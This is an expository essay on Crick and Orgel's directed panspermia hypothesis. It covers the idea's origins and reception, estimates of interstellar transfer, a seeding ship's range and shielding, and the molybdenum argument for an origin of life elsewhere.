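# Directed Panspermia: Crick and Orgel's Hypothesis That Earth Was Deliberately Seeded, and Its Use as an Answer to the Fermi Paradox

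## What Crick and Orgel proposed, and how it was received

Panspermia is the view that life on Earth came from elsewhere in space. In directed panspermia, a technological civilization deliberately seeds a planet with microorganisms. The name and the argument come from *Directed Panspermia* (Crick and Orgel, 1973), a six-page article in *Icarus*, a journal of solar system studies. Francis Crick, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, had shared the 1962 Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA. Leslie Orgel, a chemist at the Salk Institute in California, studied how life might have begun.

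Crick and Orgel asked whether life here could have started through "infection by microorganisms sent here deliberably by a technological society on another planet". An unmanned long-range spaceship would have carried the microbes to a lifeless Earth. The claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns the ancestors of bacteria and algae and attributes everything since, including humans, to ordinary evolution on this planet. It does not support stories in which visitors bred, taught or altered human beings.

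The hypothesis also bears on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and old and the absence of any sign of them. If such a civilization seeded Earth, then life on Earth is the missing sign, and the answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question "Where is everybody?" is that we are descended from alien life. Stephen Webb's catalogue of proposed solutions includes answers of this kind.

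### Earlier ideas of life from space

The idea of natural panspermia, the transfer of life without anyone's intent, is much older than Crick and Orgel's hypothesis. It grew out of Louis Pasteur's demonstration in the 1860s that microbes do not arise from lifeless broth. Many biologists concluded that life must have formed on Earth long ago, under better conditions. Others reasoned that if living things come only from living things, the first ones here must have come from another world. In 1871 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told the British Association that there were probably "countless seed-bearing meteoric stones moving about through space", and that one of them could have started life on Earth. According to Mitton (2022), in *A Short History of Panspermia from Antiquity Through the Mid-1970s*, physicists of Kelvin's day who spoke of other planets meant those in the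 solar system, not the wider galaxy. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked on the larger scale, proposing in a popular book of 1907 that habitable worlds constantly shed spores, that the pressure of starlight pushes them through space, and that a few survive to land somewhere suitable.

Crick and Orgel thought both mechanisms were unlikely to carry life between stars, because radiation would kill the spores and hardly any rocks would make the crossing. The spaceship they proposed would avoid both problems, because it could shield its cargo from radiation and be aimed at a target.

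Thomas Gold, an astrophysicist, had come closer to their idea in 1960, when he suggested that earlier visitors to Earth left microbes behind by accident, for example in their garbage. Gold's version required the visitors to make the journey themselves, whereas Crick and Orgel proposed that a civilization deliberately sent microbes on an uncrewed ship. Microbes tolerate long storage and take few resources to send in vast numbers, so a civilization could seed planets far beyond the range of any crewed ship.

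Crick and Orgel did not claim to be the first to suggest deliberate seeding either. They wrote that science fiction had often used the idea and that a number of scientists had raised it "more or less light-heartedly". Sources disagree about who raised it first. Mitton reports that some writers credit Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, and dates the first mention in the scientific literature to *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), by the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan. Jivkova's historical essay, also titled *Last and First Men*, quotes the British biochemist J.B.S. Haldane, whom Mitton does not mention in this context, as writing in 1954 of seeds "launched into space by intelligent beings". If the quotation is accurate, Mitton's date is twelve years too late.

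Stapledon's claim is weaker than Haldane's. In the novel, the last humans, doomed on Neptune, scatter "the seeds of a new humanity" among the stars and rely on sunlight to carry them. The seeding is deliberate, but the means of transport is Arrhenius's, the seeds are meant to produce people again, and the passage is about where life might go after us, not where Earth's life came from. Mitton, citing a 2021 historical note by Idan Ginsburg and Manasvi Lingam, connects the growing prominence of directed panspermia in the twentieth century with aircraft, rockets and space probes, which made it easier to imagine sending life through space.

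Sagan's own position is less clear because secondary accounts of it differ. According to Jivkova, Sagan dismissed directed panspermia as "untenable as a fundamental concept" because the very early universe could not have supported life. According to a summary on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, Shklovskii and Sagan treated panspermia as possible, and as something humans might one day attempt. The two accounts may concern different claims, since a hostile early universe is a good argument against life having always existed but not against a later civilization having launched a probe.

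### The Byurakan meeting and the 1973 conclusion

In September 1971 Crick and Orgel attended a conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence at the Byurakan Observatory in Soviet Armenia. In their paper's acknowledgments, they credited the conference with having "crystallized our ideas about Panspermia". Christian Orlic writes in Scientific American's *The Origins of Directed Panspermia* that they presented the hypothesis there, and that Sagan organized the meeting. *Icarus* received the manuscript in June 1972. Crick and Orgel thanked Sagan, Gold and the physicist Freeman Dyson for comments. Sagan was then the editor of *Icarus*, according to the library catalogue entry for Crick's *Letter from Francis Crick to Eric I. Hamilton* (1973). So although Crick and Orgel were authorities on the chemistry of life, they developed the idea among people who were looking for other civilizations.

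Crick and Orgel relied on a principle they called cosmic reversibility, which holds that if humans will soon be able to seed a lifeless planet, another society, given enough time, could have seeded ours. They concluded only that life may have reached Earth this way, and that the evidence was too poor to estimate the probability. They offered two biological clues, the importance of the rare metal molybdenum to living things and the near-uniformity of the genetic code, and described both as weak. They regarded seeding and an origin on Earth as sharply different theories. Because laboratories were already studying an origin on Earth, most of their closing pages list possible research on seeding. They asked for a proper design study of the ship, tests of how long frozen microbes last under radiation, and experiments on which present-day organisms would grow in the organic "soup" that chemists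 make to imitate the early Earth.

### Does it only move the problem?

The standard objection to any form of panspermia is that it explains nothing, because life still had to begin somewhere. Some nineteenth-century advocates avoided this objection by holding that life in the universe is eternal and so needs no origin. One was the German physician Hermann Richter, whom Mitton credits with the first modern version of the hypothesis, in 1865. Crick and Orgel could not give this answer, because they worked with a galaxy about 13 billion years old whose first stars probably had no planets. The senders, or whoever seeded them, must therefore have descended from life that began unaided.

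Crick and Orgel replied that whether life began here or arrived here is a matter of historical fact, worth knowing for its own sake. The answer also affects how one should study abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Other kinds of planet may suit it far better than Earth does. One might, for instance, have a mineral that is rare on Earth and speeds up some crucial reaction. If life began on such a planet, chemists who confine themselves to terrestrial conditions are studying the wrong ones.

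The first half of this seems to me too obvious to dispute. A detective who learns that the victim died elsewhere has learned something, even if the killer is still unknown.

The suggestion about better planets is a conjecture, and Crick and Orgel named no such mineral and no such planet.

Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, repeats an old objection. Saying that the first cell came from somewhere else is "conveniently outsourcing the mystery", and directed panspermia leaves the explanation to "someone else's biochemistry". Endres also estimates how much information a first cell needs. A computer model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 500 genes, compresses to roughly a billion bits, which Endres takes as the requirement. Reaching that total in the 500 million years that Endres allows would take about two bits a year. The chemistry of the early Earth could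 have offered something like 100 bits a second, so steady accumulation would have reached the total long before the time ran out.

Chemistry is unlikely to progress steadily, however, because reactions undo one another and molecules fall apart. Endres therefore also models progress as a random walk that moves at the minimum pace and keeps its direction for only a limited time, τ. The expected wait is then T²/2τ, where T is the 500 million years that a straight path would take. If τ is one year, the wait is about 10¹⁷ years, or about ten million times the age of the universe. For the expected wait to be 500 million years, τ would have to be 250 million years.

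The extra time available on another planet does not help much in this model. On Crick and Orgel's timetable, Earthlike planets may have existed 6.5 billion years before the solar system. If the senders took 4 billion years to evolve from microbes to engineers, as life on Earth did, chemistry had 2.5 billion years to produce their first cell. That lowers the required τ from 250 million years to 50 million, which is still implausibly long for a run of chemical luck. A better catalyst would help more, because the wait falls with the square of the speed of the chemistry, so a tenfold increase in speed shortens it a hundredfold. Crick and Orgel's rare mineral is therefore a better reply than the extra time. These figures deserve little trust, however, because Endres calls the estimates crude, and a billion bits describes a modern bacterium, which is surely more complex than the first thing that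 could copy itself.

Endres prefers an origin on Earth, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should not add causes without need, but leaves directed panspermia as "a speculative but logically open alternative". The razor is less decisive here than it looks, because seeded planets could outnumber those where life started unaided. If a fraction f of the unaided planets go on to produce senders, and each set of senders seeds N lifeless worlds, seeded planets are the majority whenever f times N is greater than one, however rare abiogenesis may be. Nobody knows f or N, so Crick and Orgel's refusal to give a probability was reasonable.

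### From *Icarus* to *Life Itself*

The popular press covered the paper under headlines such as TIME's *Were We Planted Here?* Scientists wrote to Crick with questions, and in September 1973 he replied to one of them, Eric Hamilton, about the conditions under which organisms containing DNA might survive a space voyage and entry into Earth's atmosphere. The following year *Icarus* printed a reply by W.R. Chappell and two colleagues, whom Jivkova places at the University of Colorado. They attacked the molybdenum argument but said they wanted to help anyone pursuing the theory develop "a more sophisticated approach", which suggests that they took it seriously.

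Some writers have treated Crick and Orgel's proposal as unserious. Orlic and Baker (2013), in *Flying Mother Nature's Seed Into a New Home Near the Sun*, disagree, arguing that it was a genuine alternative hypothesis and that other scientists received it as one. In *Scientific American*, Orlic adds that the paper was also a way to criticize the origin-of-life theories of the day. The text favors the serious reading, since Crick and Orgel distinguished their proposal from earlier light-hearted ones and asked other people to spend research time on it. None of this shows how likely either man privately thought it was, though Crick had a taste for this sort of risk. *Doing Someone Else's Crossword*, the Los Angeles Review of Books review of Matthew Cobb's biography *Crick: A Mind in Motion* (2025), describes him as "both the consummate insider and a scientific outlier".

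In November 1981, Crick published *Life Itself*, a book about the hypothesis. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews described him as "tentatively setting forth" the theory and admitting that there was "precious little evidence" for it, but thought the same was true of the prevailing account, in which life arose in a prebiotic soup under an atmosphere poor in oxygen. Much of the idea's appeal at the time was that the theory of an origin on Earth seemed little better supported. *The Origin of Life and Cellular Systems*, a recent review article, still quotes Crick's remark that the origin of life appeared to be "almost a miracle" because it had to meet so many conditions.

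### What the two men thought later

Orlic's research suggests that Orgel abandoned directed panspermia while Crick went on arguing for it. Orlic and Baker date Crick's advocacy up to 1981. Orgel's later publications are consistent with a loss of interest. His *The Origin of Life on Earth* starts from a lifeless young planet and gives a central place to the idea that self-replicating RNA, the chemical relative of DNA, was a critical step. *Prebiotic Chemistry and the Origin of the RNA World* (Orgel, 2004) reviews the chemistry that might have led to such RNA. These publications are indirect evidence at best, since Orgel had also worked on such chemistry before 1973. The Salk Institute's obituary of Orgel (2007) listed directed panspermia among his "purely theoretical investigations".

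In 1993 Crick and Orgel looked back on their early speculations in the *FASEB Journal*. OpenMind's *Francis Crick, the Detective of Life* (2016) presents this article as the end of the episode. On that account, the 1973 hypothesis responded to the problem that cells need proteins to make nucleic acids and nucleic acids to make proteins. In the 1980s, biochemists discovered that RNA can act as an enzyme, so one kind of molecule could have done both jobs. The 1993 article accordingly pointed to nucleic acids as early catalysts and no longer mentioned an extraterrestrial society.

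This account is too simple. The chicken-and-egg problem does not appear in the 1973 paper. Crick had also suggested in 1968 that RNA came first and might have catalyzed its own copying, as James Watson recalls in a passage reproduced on *The RNA World and Other Origin-of-Life Theories*, a website that favors an origin in space. Crick had therefore already guessed at the solution when he and Orgel wrote their paper. Confirmation of that guess made an origin on Earth more credible but did not remove the reason for doubt. The same website quotes Crick in 1993 saying that the gap between the soup and the first RNA capable of natural selection "looks forbiddingly wide". Leaving a hypothesis out of an article also does not amount to retracting it.

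### Where it stands in 2025 and 2026

Origin-of-life researchers now mostly argue about other questions, such as which chemistry came first. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, says that the most widely accepted theory of life's origin is the RNA world, in which RNA served as both gene and enzyme before DNA and proteins took over, but that important issues remain open. The scientific critics Higgs describes think either that something else had to precede RNA or that RNA should not have the central place. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025), for example, proposes networks of molecules that catalyze one another's formation as an alternative worth serious research.

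The researchers who do mention an arrival from space tend to be brief. *Primitive Oligomeric RNAs at the Origins of Life on Earth* (2023) dismisses it as "extremely unlikely" because the journey would mean thousands to billions of years in the vacuum of space. This is a strong argument against drifting spores, but a weaker one against Crick and Orgel, who proposed a shielded ship for that reason. Endres is unusual in considering deliberate seeding at all.

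Natural panspermia has regained some respectability, though headlines sometimes confuse it with the directed kind. In *Scientists are now seriously asking if humans were seeded by aliens*, O'Callaghan (2026) reports on the building blocks of life that American and Japanese spacecraft have brought back from asteroids. The physicist Paul Davies recalls in the article that "everybody laughed" when the idea was first proposed. Organic molecules in an asteroid make it more plausible that Earth received ingredients for life from space. They are not evidence that anyone sent life here, and if anything they weaken that case, because life on a young planet supplied with these ingredients is easier to explain without outside help.

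Directed panspermia now gets most of its attention as something humans might do. The philosopher Gary O'Brien, whom Jivkova cites, argues that humans should not seed other planets because they could not give any sentient creatures that evolved there a reasonable chance of a good life. Crick and Orgel also opposed seeding for the time being, and ended their paper by warning that humans should "under no circumstances" risk infecting other planets until they knew far more about how often life arises on its own.

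## Could an earlier civilization have seeded Earth?

Crick and Orgel's argument that someone could have seeded Earth rests on five premises:

1. Life is very unlikely to travel between stars by natural means.
2. A technological civilization had time to arise before life appeared on Earth.
3. The galaxy contains planets that are habitable but lifeless.
4. An unmanned ship could deliver living microbes to such a planet.
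5. Some civilization would want to send one.

The argument does not strictly depend on the claim about natural transfer. A civilization could have sent microbes even if they crossed easily between stars on their own. But then nobody would need a civilization to explain life on Earth, and few habitable planets would have stayed lifeless for long.

### Natural transfer between stars

Crick and Orgel took their two objections to natural panspermia from Carl Sagan. Sagan argued that even the most radiation-resistant spore known would almost certainly receive a fatal dose on the way from another star, and that probably no meteorite from outside the Solar System had ever reached the Earth's surface. Crick and Orgel acknowledged that these arguments might not be conclusive.

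The argument about meteorites now looks wrong. In 2017 astronomers found 'Oumuamua, the first large object seen passing through the Solar System from elsewhere. The comets Borisov and 3I/ATLAS followed in 2019 and 2025, and Villellas (2026), in *Objeto interestelar*, counted three such objects as of November 2026. But telescopes miss most small bodies, which should be far more common. Cao, Plavchan and Summers (2024), in *The Implications of 'Oumuamua on Panspermia*, started from an estimate of one 'Oumuamua-sized object, about 100 meters across, in every ten cubic astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun). They assumed that numbers rise steeply as size falls, roughly as the power 3.6. On that assumption, about 200 million interstellar bodies of a meter or more struck Earth in its first 800 million years. The extremes of their range for the exponent,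 3.1 and 4.1, make the total about ten times smaller or larger, so even the lowest estimate is far above Sagan's zero.

Hardly any of these rocks would have carried life. Adams and Napier (2022) estimate in *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems* that between one part in 10¹³ and one part in 10¹⁰ of the rock ejected from a system with an Earth-like planet could hold living material. For 200 million impacts, that gives between 0.00002 and 0.02 life-bearing arrivals, even if every system had an inhabited planet and every organism survived the trip. Combining two models is crude, but the result fits Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the chance of interstellar rocks having seeded Earth is below 1 in 100,000.

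Rocks were more likely to carry life to Earth when the Sun was young. Most stars form in clusters, where they are about a thousand times more densely packed than in the open galaxy and move about 40 times more slowly relative to one another, so a planetary system captures passing rocks more easily. Adams and Napier estimate the expected number of seedings of Earth at about 3 in 100,000 for the Sun's birth cluster and 5 in 10 billion for the wider galaxy. These figures don't account for life that arrives but fails to establish itself, and the cluster figure assumes that life arose on a neighboring planet before the stars dispersed.

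*Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth* (Turyshev 2026) follows a rock through each stage from launch to landing and compares the possible sources. Rocks from other stars are unlikely sources for two reasons. The Solar System captures objects efficiently only if they approach at less than about 4 kilometers per second, whereas 3I/ATLAS approached at 58. The flights are also so long that microbes would need far more than a meter of rock around them. Turyshev concludes that early Mars is the only serious natural source apart from Earth itself. Martian meteorites prove that rocks make the trip, and about 1 percent of the rocks that impacts knock off Mars reach Earth within 16,000 years, so if life did come from Mars, no civilization had to send it.

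Sagan's point about radiation holds for bare spores but not for cells deep inside rock or ice. Kakharov and Loeb (2026), in *Galactic panspermia by interstellar objects*, modeled resistant frozen cells inside such bodies and found that 4.4 percent would still be viable after 100 million years, but only about one in ten million after a billion. In their model, natural transfer fails mainly because living cells rarely get into an object that leaves its system, and such an object rarely meets a planet. Crick and Orgel were therefore right about natural transfer between stars, but partly for the wrong reasons. The corrected reasons suit their hypothesis better, because senders who deliberately load the cells and aim them at a planet avoid both problems.

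### Was there time?

Crick and Orgel calculated a head start of 6.5 billion years by taking the galaxy's age as 13 billion years and subtracting the 2 billion before stars similar to the Sun appeared and the 4.5 billion since the Solar System formed. The development from first life to technology takes up another 4 billion years, which leaves 2.5 billion for both the origin of life and the voyage.

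Current age estimates barely change the calculation. The star Kepler-444 is about 11.2 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth, so small and presumably rocky planets existed some 6.6 billion years before the Solar System. The comet 3I/ATLAS may be weaker evidence of the same kind. *The Feasibility of a Spacecraft Flyby with the Third Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) estimates its age at 3 to 11 billion years from its motion, and Digital Journal's *Interstellar comet likely far older than Solar System* (2026) reports that it could be nearly three times as old as the Solar System. It contains water, carbon dioxide and organic matter. If the older dates are right, the raw materials of life had gathered into solid bodies very early, though this would not show that habitable planets existed then.

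The senders also had slightly more time than the sum implies, because their ship only had to arrive before life appeared on Earth, which Cao and colleagues estimate happened about 0.8 billion years after the planet formed.

If evolution ran at Earth's pace, a civilization on a planet of average age would still have arisen too late to seed Earth. In Kakharov and Loeb's model of the galaxy, the stars that supply interstellar objects have a mean age of 7.4 billion years. A planet that old would have had 2.8 billion years before the Solar System formed and 3.6 billion before life appeared on Earth, but evolution here took 4 billion. Any senders must have had an older star than average or evolved faster than we did.

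The figure of 4 billion years is a guess from a single, biased case. Observers can only arise on a planet where evolution produces them before the star grows too hot, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually fast. If 10 billion years is more typical, almost no civilization would have arisen early enough to seed Earth. Crick and Orgel meant only to show that the timing was possible, and their calculation does that.

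### Lifeless but habitable planets

In 1973 nobody had detected a planet around another star, and Crick and Orgel called the evidence for habitable ones "weak and indirect". Astronomers have since found thousands of planets. Cao and colleagues estimate that the galaxy has about a billion Earth-sized planets in habitable zones, where surface water could be liquid.

It is still unknown whether any of these worlds are lifeless. Crick and Orgel could only postulate that on some of them an organic soup had existed for billions of years without producing anything that copies itself. Such planets would mostly lack oxygen, so animals would do poorly there, but the right microbes would do well.

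Directed panspermia requires life to be rare enough to leave planets empty but common enough to have produced the senders. With a billion planets, both conditions are easy to meet. If life arises on its own on one planet in a million, a thousand planets have native life and nearly all the others are empty. Natural panspermia would not fill them, because it would seed only about 100,000 worlds, or one in ten thousand, even by the optimistic estimate of Cao and colleagues. It is harder to know whether any of the thousand planets with native life produced a civilization, let alone did so some 4 billion years ago.

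### The ship and its range

The ship Crick and Orgel sketched would carry 1,000 kilograms of cargo, including several kinds of microbe with simple but different needs. One candidate was blue-green algae, which can live on carbon dioxide, water and light. In the passage daviddarling.info quotes, the payload consists of ten samples of 10¹⁶ microbes each, or a hundred samples of 10¹⁵, for a total of 10¹⁷. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so the microbes would weigh roughly 100 kilograms, leaving nine-tenths of the payload for packaging.

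The ship could travel slowly because nobody would be waiting for it to arrive. Its range would be its speed multiplied by how long its cargo could survive. Crick and Orgel cited the microbiologist Peter Sneath, who concluded in 1962 that microbes could probably survive for more than a million years if protected and kept close to absolute zero. The table gives the range at each of the three speeds Crick and Orgel mentioned, for Sneath's million years and for 100 million years.

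| Speed | Range if microbes survive 1 million years | Range if microbes survive 100 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 miles per hour | about 90 light years | about 9,000 light years |
| One-thousandth of light speed | 1,000 light years | 100,000 light years |
| One-hundredth of light speed | 10,000 light years | 1,000,000 light years |

Crick and Orgel wrote that a ship travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could infect most of the galaxy's planets within 100 million years. They took the galaxy's radius to be 100,000 light years, but modern estimates are nearer half that, so 100 million years is roughly the time needed to cross the whole galaxy. Sneath's figure covers only a hundredth of that time.

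Kakharov and Loeb's survival model closes the gap, provided that the ship protects its cargo as well as rock or ice would. If 4.4 percent of 10¹⁷ microbes survived for 100 million years, more than 10¹⁵ would arrive alive. Even after a billion years, about ten billion would remain. Centauri Dreams describes a similar estimate by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden, who think that known organisms might remain viable in comet ice for tens to hundreds of millions of years. Longer survival greatly improves the odds because it brings more stars within range. Several million stars lie within 1,000 light years of Earth, while nearly all of the galaxy's 100 billion or more lie within 100,000 light years.

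These survival times are extrapolations, however. Sky at Night Magazine's *Panspermia* reports that organisms living inside rocks withstood the EXPOSE experiments in orbit, and Turyshev cites a test on the International Space Station in which microbes survived for three years. A survival time of 100 million years would be more than 30 million times as long. Deep cold also stops cells from repairing themselves while radiation damage accumulates. *Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS* (Kakharov and Loeb, 2026) cites experiments in which bacteria repaired broken DNA at −15 °C, but interstellar space is far colder.

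The shielding would also be heavy. Turyshev estimates that flights of 100,000 to 10 million years would need half a meter to a meter of rock, and flights of more than 100 million years would need much more. A payload of 1,000 kilograms might occupy a cubic meter. A shell one meter thick around it would weigh 40 to 60 tonnes if made of rock, or about 15 if made of ice, so most of the ship's mass would be shielding.

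Crick and Orgel recognized that the ship would have to find its target star and slow down on arrival. In their paper on 3I/ATLAS, Kakharov and Loeb calculate that a collision at 60 kilometers per second releases more than 400 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. A collision at a thousandth of the speed of light releases about 10,000 times the energy of TNT. Landing is easier once the ship has slowed to the speed of an ordinary meteor. According to Turyshev, the heat of entry probably sterilizes only the outer 2 to 5 centimeters of a small rock. McKay, Davies and Worden point out that grains a tenth of a millimeter wide can hold many microbes and still enter an atmosphere without heating much.

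*Pulsar Positioning System* (Vidal, 2017) describes how a craft could navigate by timing the X-ray pulses from pulsars, the fast-spinning remnants of dead stars, to fix its position to within perhaps 100 meters. The detectors would have to keep working for the whole trip. Crick and Orgel thought this was the hardest problem, since nobody knew how to build components that last thousands or millions of years.

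Two later proposals depend less on machinery. Michael Mautner, who has argued for seeding other systems since a 1979 paper with Gregory Matloff, favors solar sails. In one design, a sail about 540 meters in radius carries 10 kilograms at 0.05% of light speed, half Crick and Orgel's figure. It would reach the star Fomalhaut, 25 light years away, in 50,000 years, and the star's light would slow it down. McKay, Davies and Worden would put the microbes in a comet that is leaving the Solar System and let it shed microbe-carrying dust along its path. The comet would shield the microbes and has no parts to fail, but its long-term path is almost impossible to predict, and it would take 100,000 to a million years to pass near another star.

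Crick and Orgel's forecasts about human technology have a mixed record. They expected astronomers to locate planets around other stars within a few decades, which happened in the 1990s. They expected workable nuclear engines in about the same time, but no spacecraft has yet left the Solar System on nuclear propulsion. Long-lived components, for which they gave no date, are still beyond current technology. The two Voyager probes have flown for almost half a century, a tiny fraction of even the shortest voyage in the paper. Centauri Dreams suggests that humans might be able to seed other planets within a century or two. None of the obstacles appears to be a law of nature, which is what matters for the argument that an earlier civilization could have seeded Earth.

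### Why would anyone send it?

Seeding brings the senders no direct benefit. Crick and Orgel suggested that a society might do it to demonstrate its technology or, more probably, out of "some form of missionary zeal". If the senders resembled us, the urge would be strong once they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were alone and could bring life to most habitable planets. Crick and Orgel thought that humans might feel the same temptation, given the "precarious situation on Earth", but warned against acting on it yet.

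Humans are the only evidence we have of how beings like us would choose, and they disagree about whether to seed other worlds. Mautner favors seeding, arguing that life based on genes and proteins is valuable in itself and that we should secure its future. McKay, Davies and Worden find seeding defensible only if there turn out to be many habitable but lifeless worlds. They note that nobody can prove a planet is lifeless, and that introduced organisms might wipe out native life too sparse or too strange to detect. A comet that seeded a barren planet might also go on to contaminate an inhabited one. Other critics object that seeding is irreversible or, like O'Brien, that sentient creatures might evolve and have bad lives.

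Even in a divided society, one determined group could be enough to seed other planets. Centauri Dreams notes that seeding is relatively cheap compared with sending instruments or people. A civilization that lasted a million years would have many chances to reverse a decision against seeding, and a launch could not be recalled. However, a society stable enough to last that long might also be able to enforce a ban, and nobody who paid for the ship would live to see the result. Human advocates of seeding have published papers but have not yet launched a mission.

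Senders who thought it wrong to harm native life might have chosen a planet like the early Earth. McKay, Davies and Worden suggest avoiding such harm by aiming at the disk of gas and dust around a newborn star, where nothing can be alive yet. A newly formed planet is the next safest choice.

### Cosmic reversibility

Crick and Orgel connected the premises with what they called a "theorem" of cosmic reversibility. The name echoes microscopic reversibility, the chemical principle that every elementary step of a reaction can also run backward.

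Cosmic reversibility, which is not a mathematical theorem, relies on physics and chemistry being the same everywhere. If engineers on Earth could seed another planet, then engineers elsewhere could have seeded Earth. This is a good answer to the claim that seeding is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that such engineers existed.

Estimating the probability that Earth was seeded would also require knowing how many civilizations existed within range some 4 billion years ago, what share of them launched ships, how likely Earth was to be a target, and how likely the microbes were to establish themselves. The result depends enormously on the number of civilizations. Suppose that 5 million stars were within 1,000 light years. If one star in a thousand had produced a civilization by then, there were 5,000 possible senders, and seeding was a serious prospect even if very few of them tried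 it. If the figure was one in a trillion, there was probably no civilization anywhere in the galaxy. Crick and Orgel had no evidence that could decide between these cases, and nobody has any now. A successful human seeding mission would not help much, because it would show that a civilization can seed a planet but not how many earlier civilizations existed.

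## Do living things carry traces of an origin elsewhere?

Showing that someone seeded Earth, not just that someone could have, would require evidence such as a trace of the senders' planet in living organisms. Crick and Orgel called their clues, molybdenum and the genetic code, "two weak facts that could be relevant".

How strongly a fact about living things supports directed panspermia depends on how much more likely that fact is if someone seeded Earth than if life began here. If the odds of seeding were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a fact twice as likely under seeding would raise them to 1 to 500. Even a fact that looks odd would leave the odds unchanged if it were equally likely either way.

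### A rare metal that life depends on

Crick and Orgel reasoned that the chemistry of organisms must partly reflect the place where they evolved. According to Orlic's history in Scientific American, natural selection should favor an organism that can use a common substitute over one that needs a very rare element. If organisms depend on a rare element anyway, perhaps their ancestors lived where it was plentiful.

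Crick and Orgel thought molybdenum might be a trace of an origin elsewhere. Many enzymes need it, yet they gave Earth's content as only 0.02% molybdenum, compared with 0.20% chromium and 3.18% nickel, which they thought relatively unimportant to life. They admitted that one example proved nothing. They would have been more impressed if the elements in living things had, as a whole, matched those abundant in some class of star, such as "molybdenum stars".

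Their percentages do not describe any place where a microbe would live. *On the Possible Origin and Evolution of the Genetic Code* (Jukes, 1974) lists the same metals in the Earth's crust and in seawater.

| Metal | Earth, according to Crick and Orgel (parts per million) | Crust, according to Jukes (parts per million) | Seawater, according to Jukes (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2,000 | 200 | 0.05 |
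| Nickel | 31,800 | 80 | 0.1 to 5.4 |
| Molybdenum | 200 | 15 | 0.3 to 10 |

Crick and Orgel's nickel figure is about 400 times the figure for Earth's crust. It looks like an estimate for the whole planet, which has most of its nickel in the core. Modern estimates for the whole Earth are about 1.8% nickel, 0.5% chromium and less than 2 parts per million of molybdenum, so Crick and Orgel overstated the molybdenum roughly a hundredfold. Molybdenum is therefore even rarer than they thought, but this does not help their argument, because organisms do not draw their metals from the core.

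Jukes argued that the sea is the right comparison. Biochemists then knew of six trace elements that enzymes use directly: iron, zinc, copper, manganese, molybdenum and selenium. In the crust, the most common of these is more than 500,000 times as abundant as the rarest. In seawater, their average concentrations all lie between 1 and 11 parts per billion, and chromium falls below that range. Molybdenum is the most abundant transition metal in today's ocean. Its concentration in the crust is at least a thousand times higher on Jukes's figures, but marine microbes depend on the metal dissolved in the water.

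Crick accepted the point. By 1977 he thought that the molybdenum argument had no foundation, four years before he published *Life Itself*.

He may have given it up too easily, because the reply holds only if the early ocean resembled today's. Most molybdenum in the sea now comes from rocks on land, where oxygen converts it into a soluble form, and the early Earth had almost no free oxygen. According to NASA, the ocean held negligible molybdenum until about 1.4 billion years ago and approached modern levels only about 500 million years ago. Life began in water poor in molybdenum, so its need for the metal is again a puzzle.

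In 2026, a NASA-funded team led by Betül Kaçar at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined geological records of molybdenum with a reconstruction of its use along the branches of the tree of life. They concluded that microbes were using the metal between about 3.7 and 3.1 billion years ago, at least 1.7 billion years before the ocean had much of it.

Kaçar argues that molybdenum was worth the trouble of obtaining because it speeds up reactions on many substances and under varied chemical conditions, and that seafloor hydrothermal vents could have supplied it locally. *Planetary sources of bio-essential nutrients on a prebiotic world* likewise identifies vents and hot springs as the main sources of metals before oxygen began to weather the land. Microbes may also have been able to use undissolved forms of molybdenum. *Biological evolution is constrained by geochemistry* points out that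 the textbook rule that organisms can use molybdenum only as molybdate, its dissolved form, comes mainly from studies of organisms that breathe oxygen.

### Did the first cells already use it?

If the first microbes came from a world rich in molybdenum, they should have used the metal from the start. One test is whether the last universal common ancestor, the most recent organism or population from which all known life descends, used it. Taken at face value, Kaçar's dates for molybdenum use are later than most of the recent estimates of when that ancestor lived, which would mean that organisms began using molybdenum on Earth.

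However, some of the machinery looks older. Most molybdenum enzymes hold the metal in a small organic molecule, a cofactor. *Evolutionary plasticity and functional repurposing of the essential metabolic enzyme MoeA* traces MoeA, which helps make this cofactor, back to the common ancestor. *Semiartificial CO2 Fixation Using Metal-Dependent Formate Dehydrogenase* describes a similar ancestry for some enzymes that use the cofactor.

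Neither finding settles which metal the ancestor used, because the cofactor can also hold tungsten. According to *Bioinformatics of Metalloproteins and Metalloproteomes*, some microbes use tungsten in it, including archaea that live in very hot places. (Archaea look much like bacteria but form a separate branch of life.) *The active site structure and catalytic mechanism of arsenite oxidase* restates an older theory that life used tungsten first because it was easier to obtain in an ocean without oxygen. Kaçar's team found that the use of both metals is ancient and saw no need to assume a simple sequence from one to the other.

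So another element can replace molybdenum in some of its roles. Crick and Orgel had worried that molybdenum might be irreplaceable in nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into compounds that cells can use. The usual enzyme for this holds molybdenum in a different cofactor, which does not take tungsten. Some bacteria have backup versions of the enzyme that use vanadium instead of molybdenum, or only iron, but these are less efficient.

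This undermines the premise that selection should favor common elements. Selection favors a common substitute only if it works nearly as well as the rare element. *Intermediate stages in the origin of metabolism at a phosphorylating hydrothermal vent* gives the example of selenium, which makes up only about 5 parts in 100 million of the crust. Yet selenium is part of selenocysteine, an amino acid that many organisms build into proteins, and of enzymes in one of the oldest known ways of fixing carbon dioxide. Silicon, by contrast, makes up more than a quarter of the crust, but most organisms hardly use it.

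Crick and Orgel were also wrong about nickel. *Planetary sources of bio-essential nutrients* lists it among the metals that methane-producing microbes need for the same ancient carbon pathway. The contrast they drew between an important rare metal and an unimportant common one has largely disappeared.

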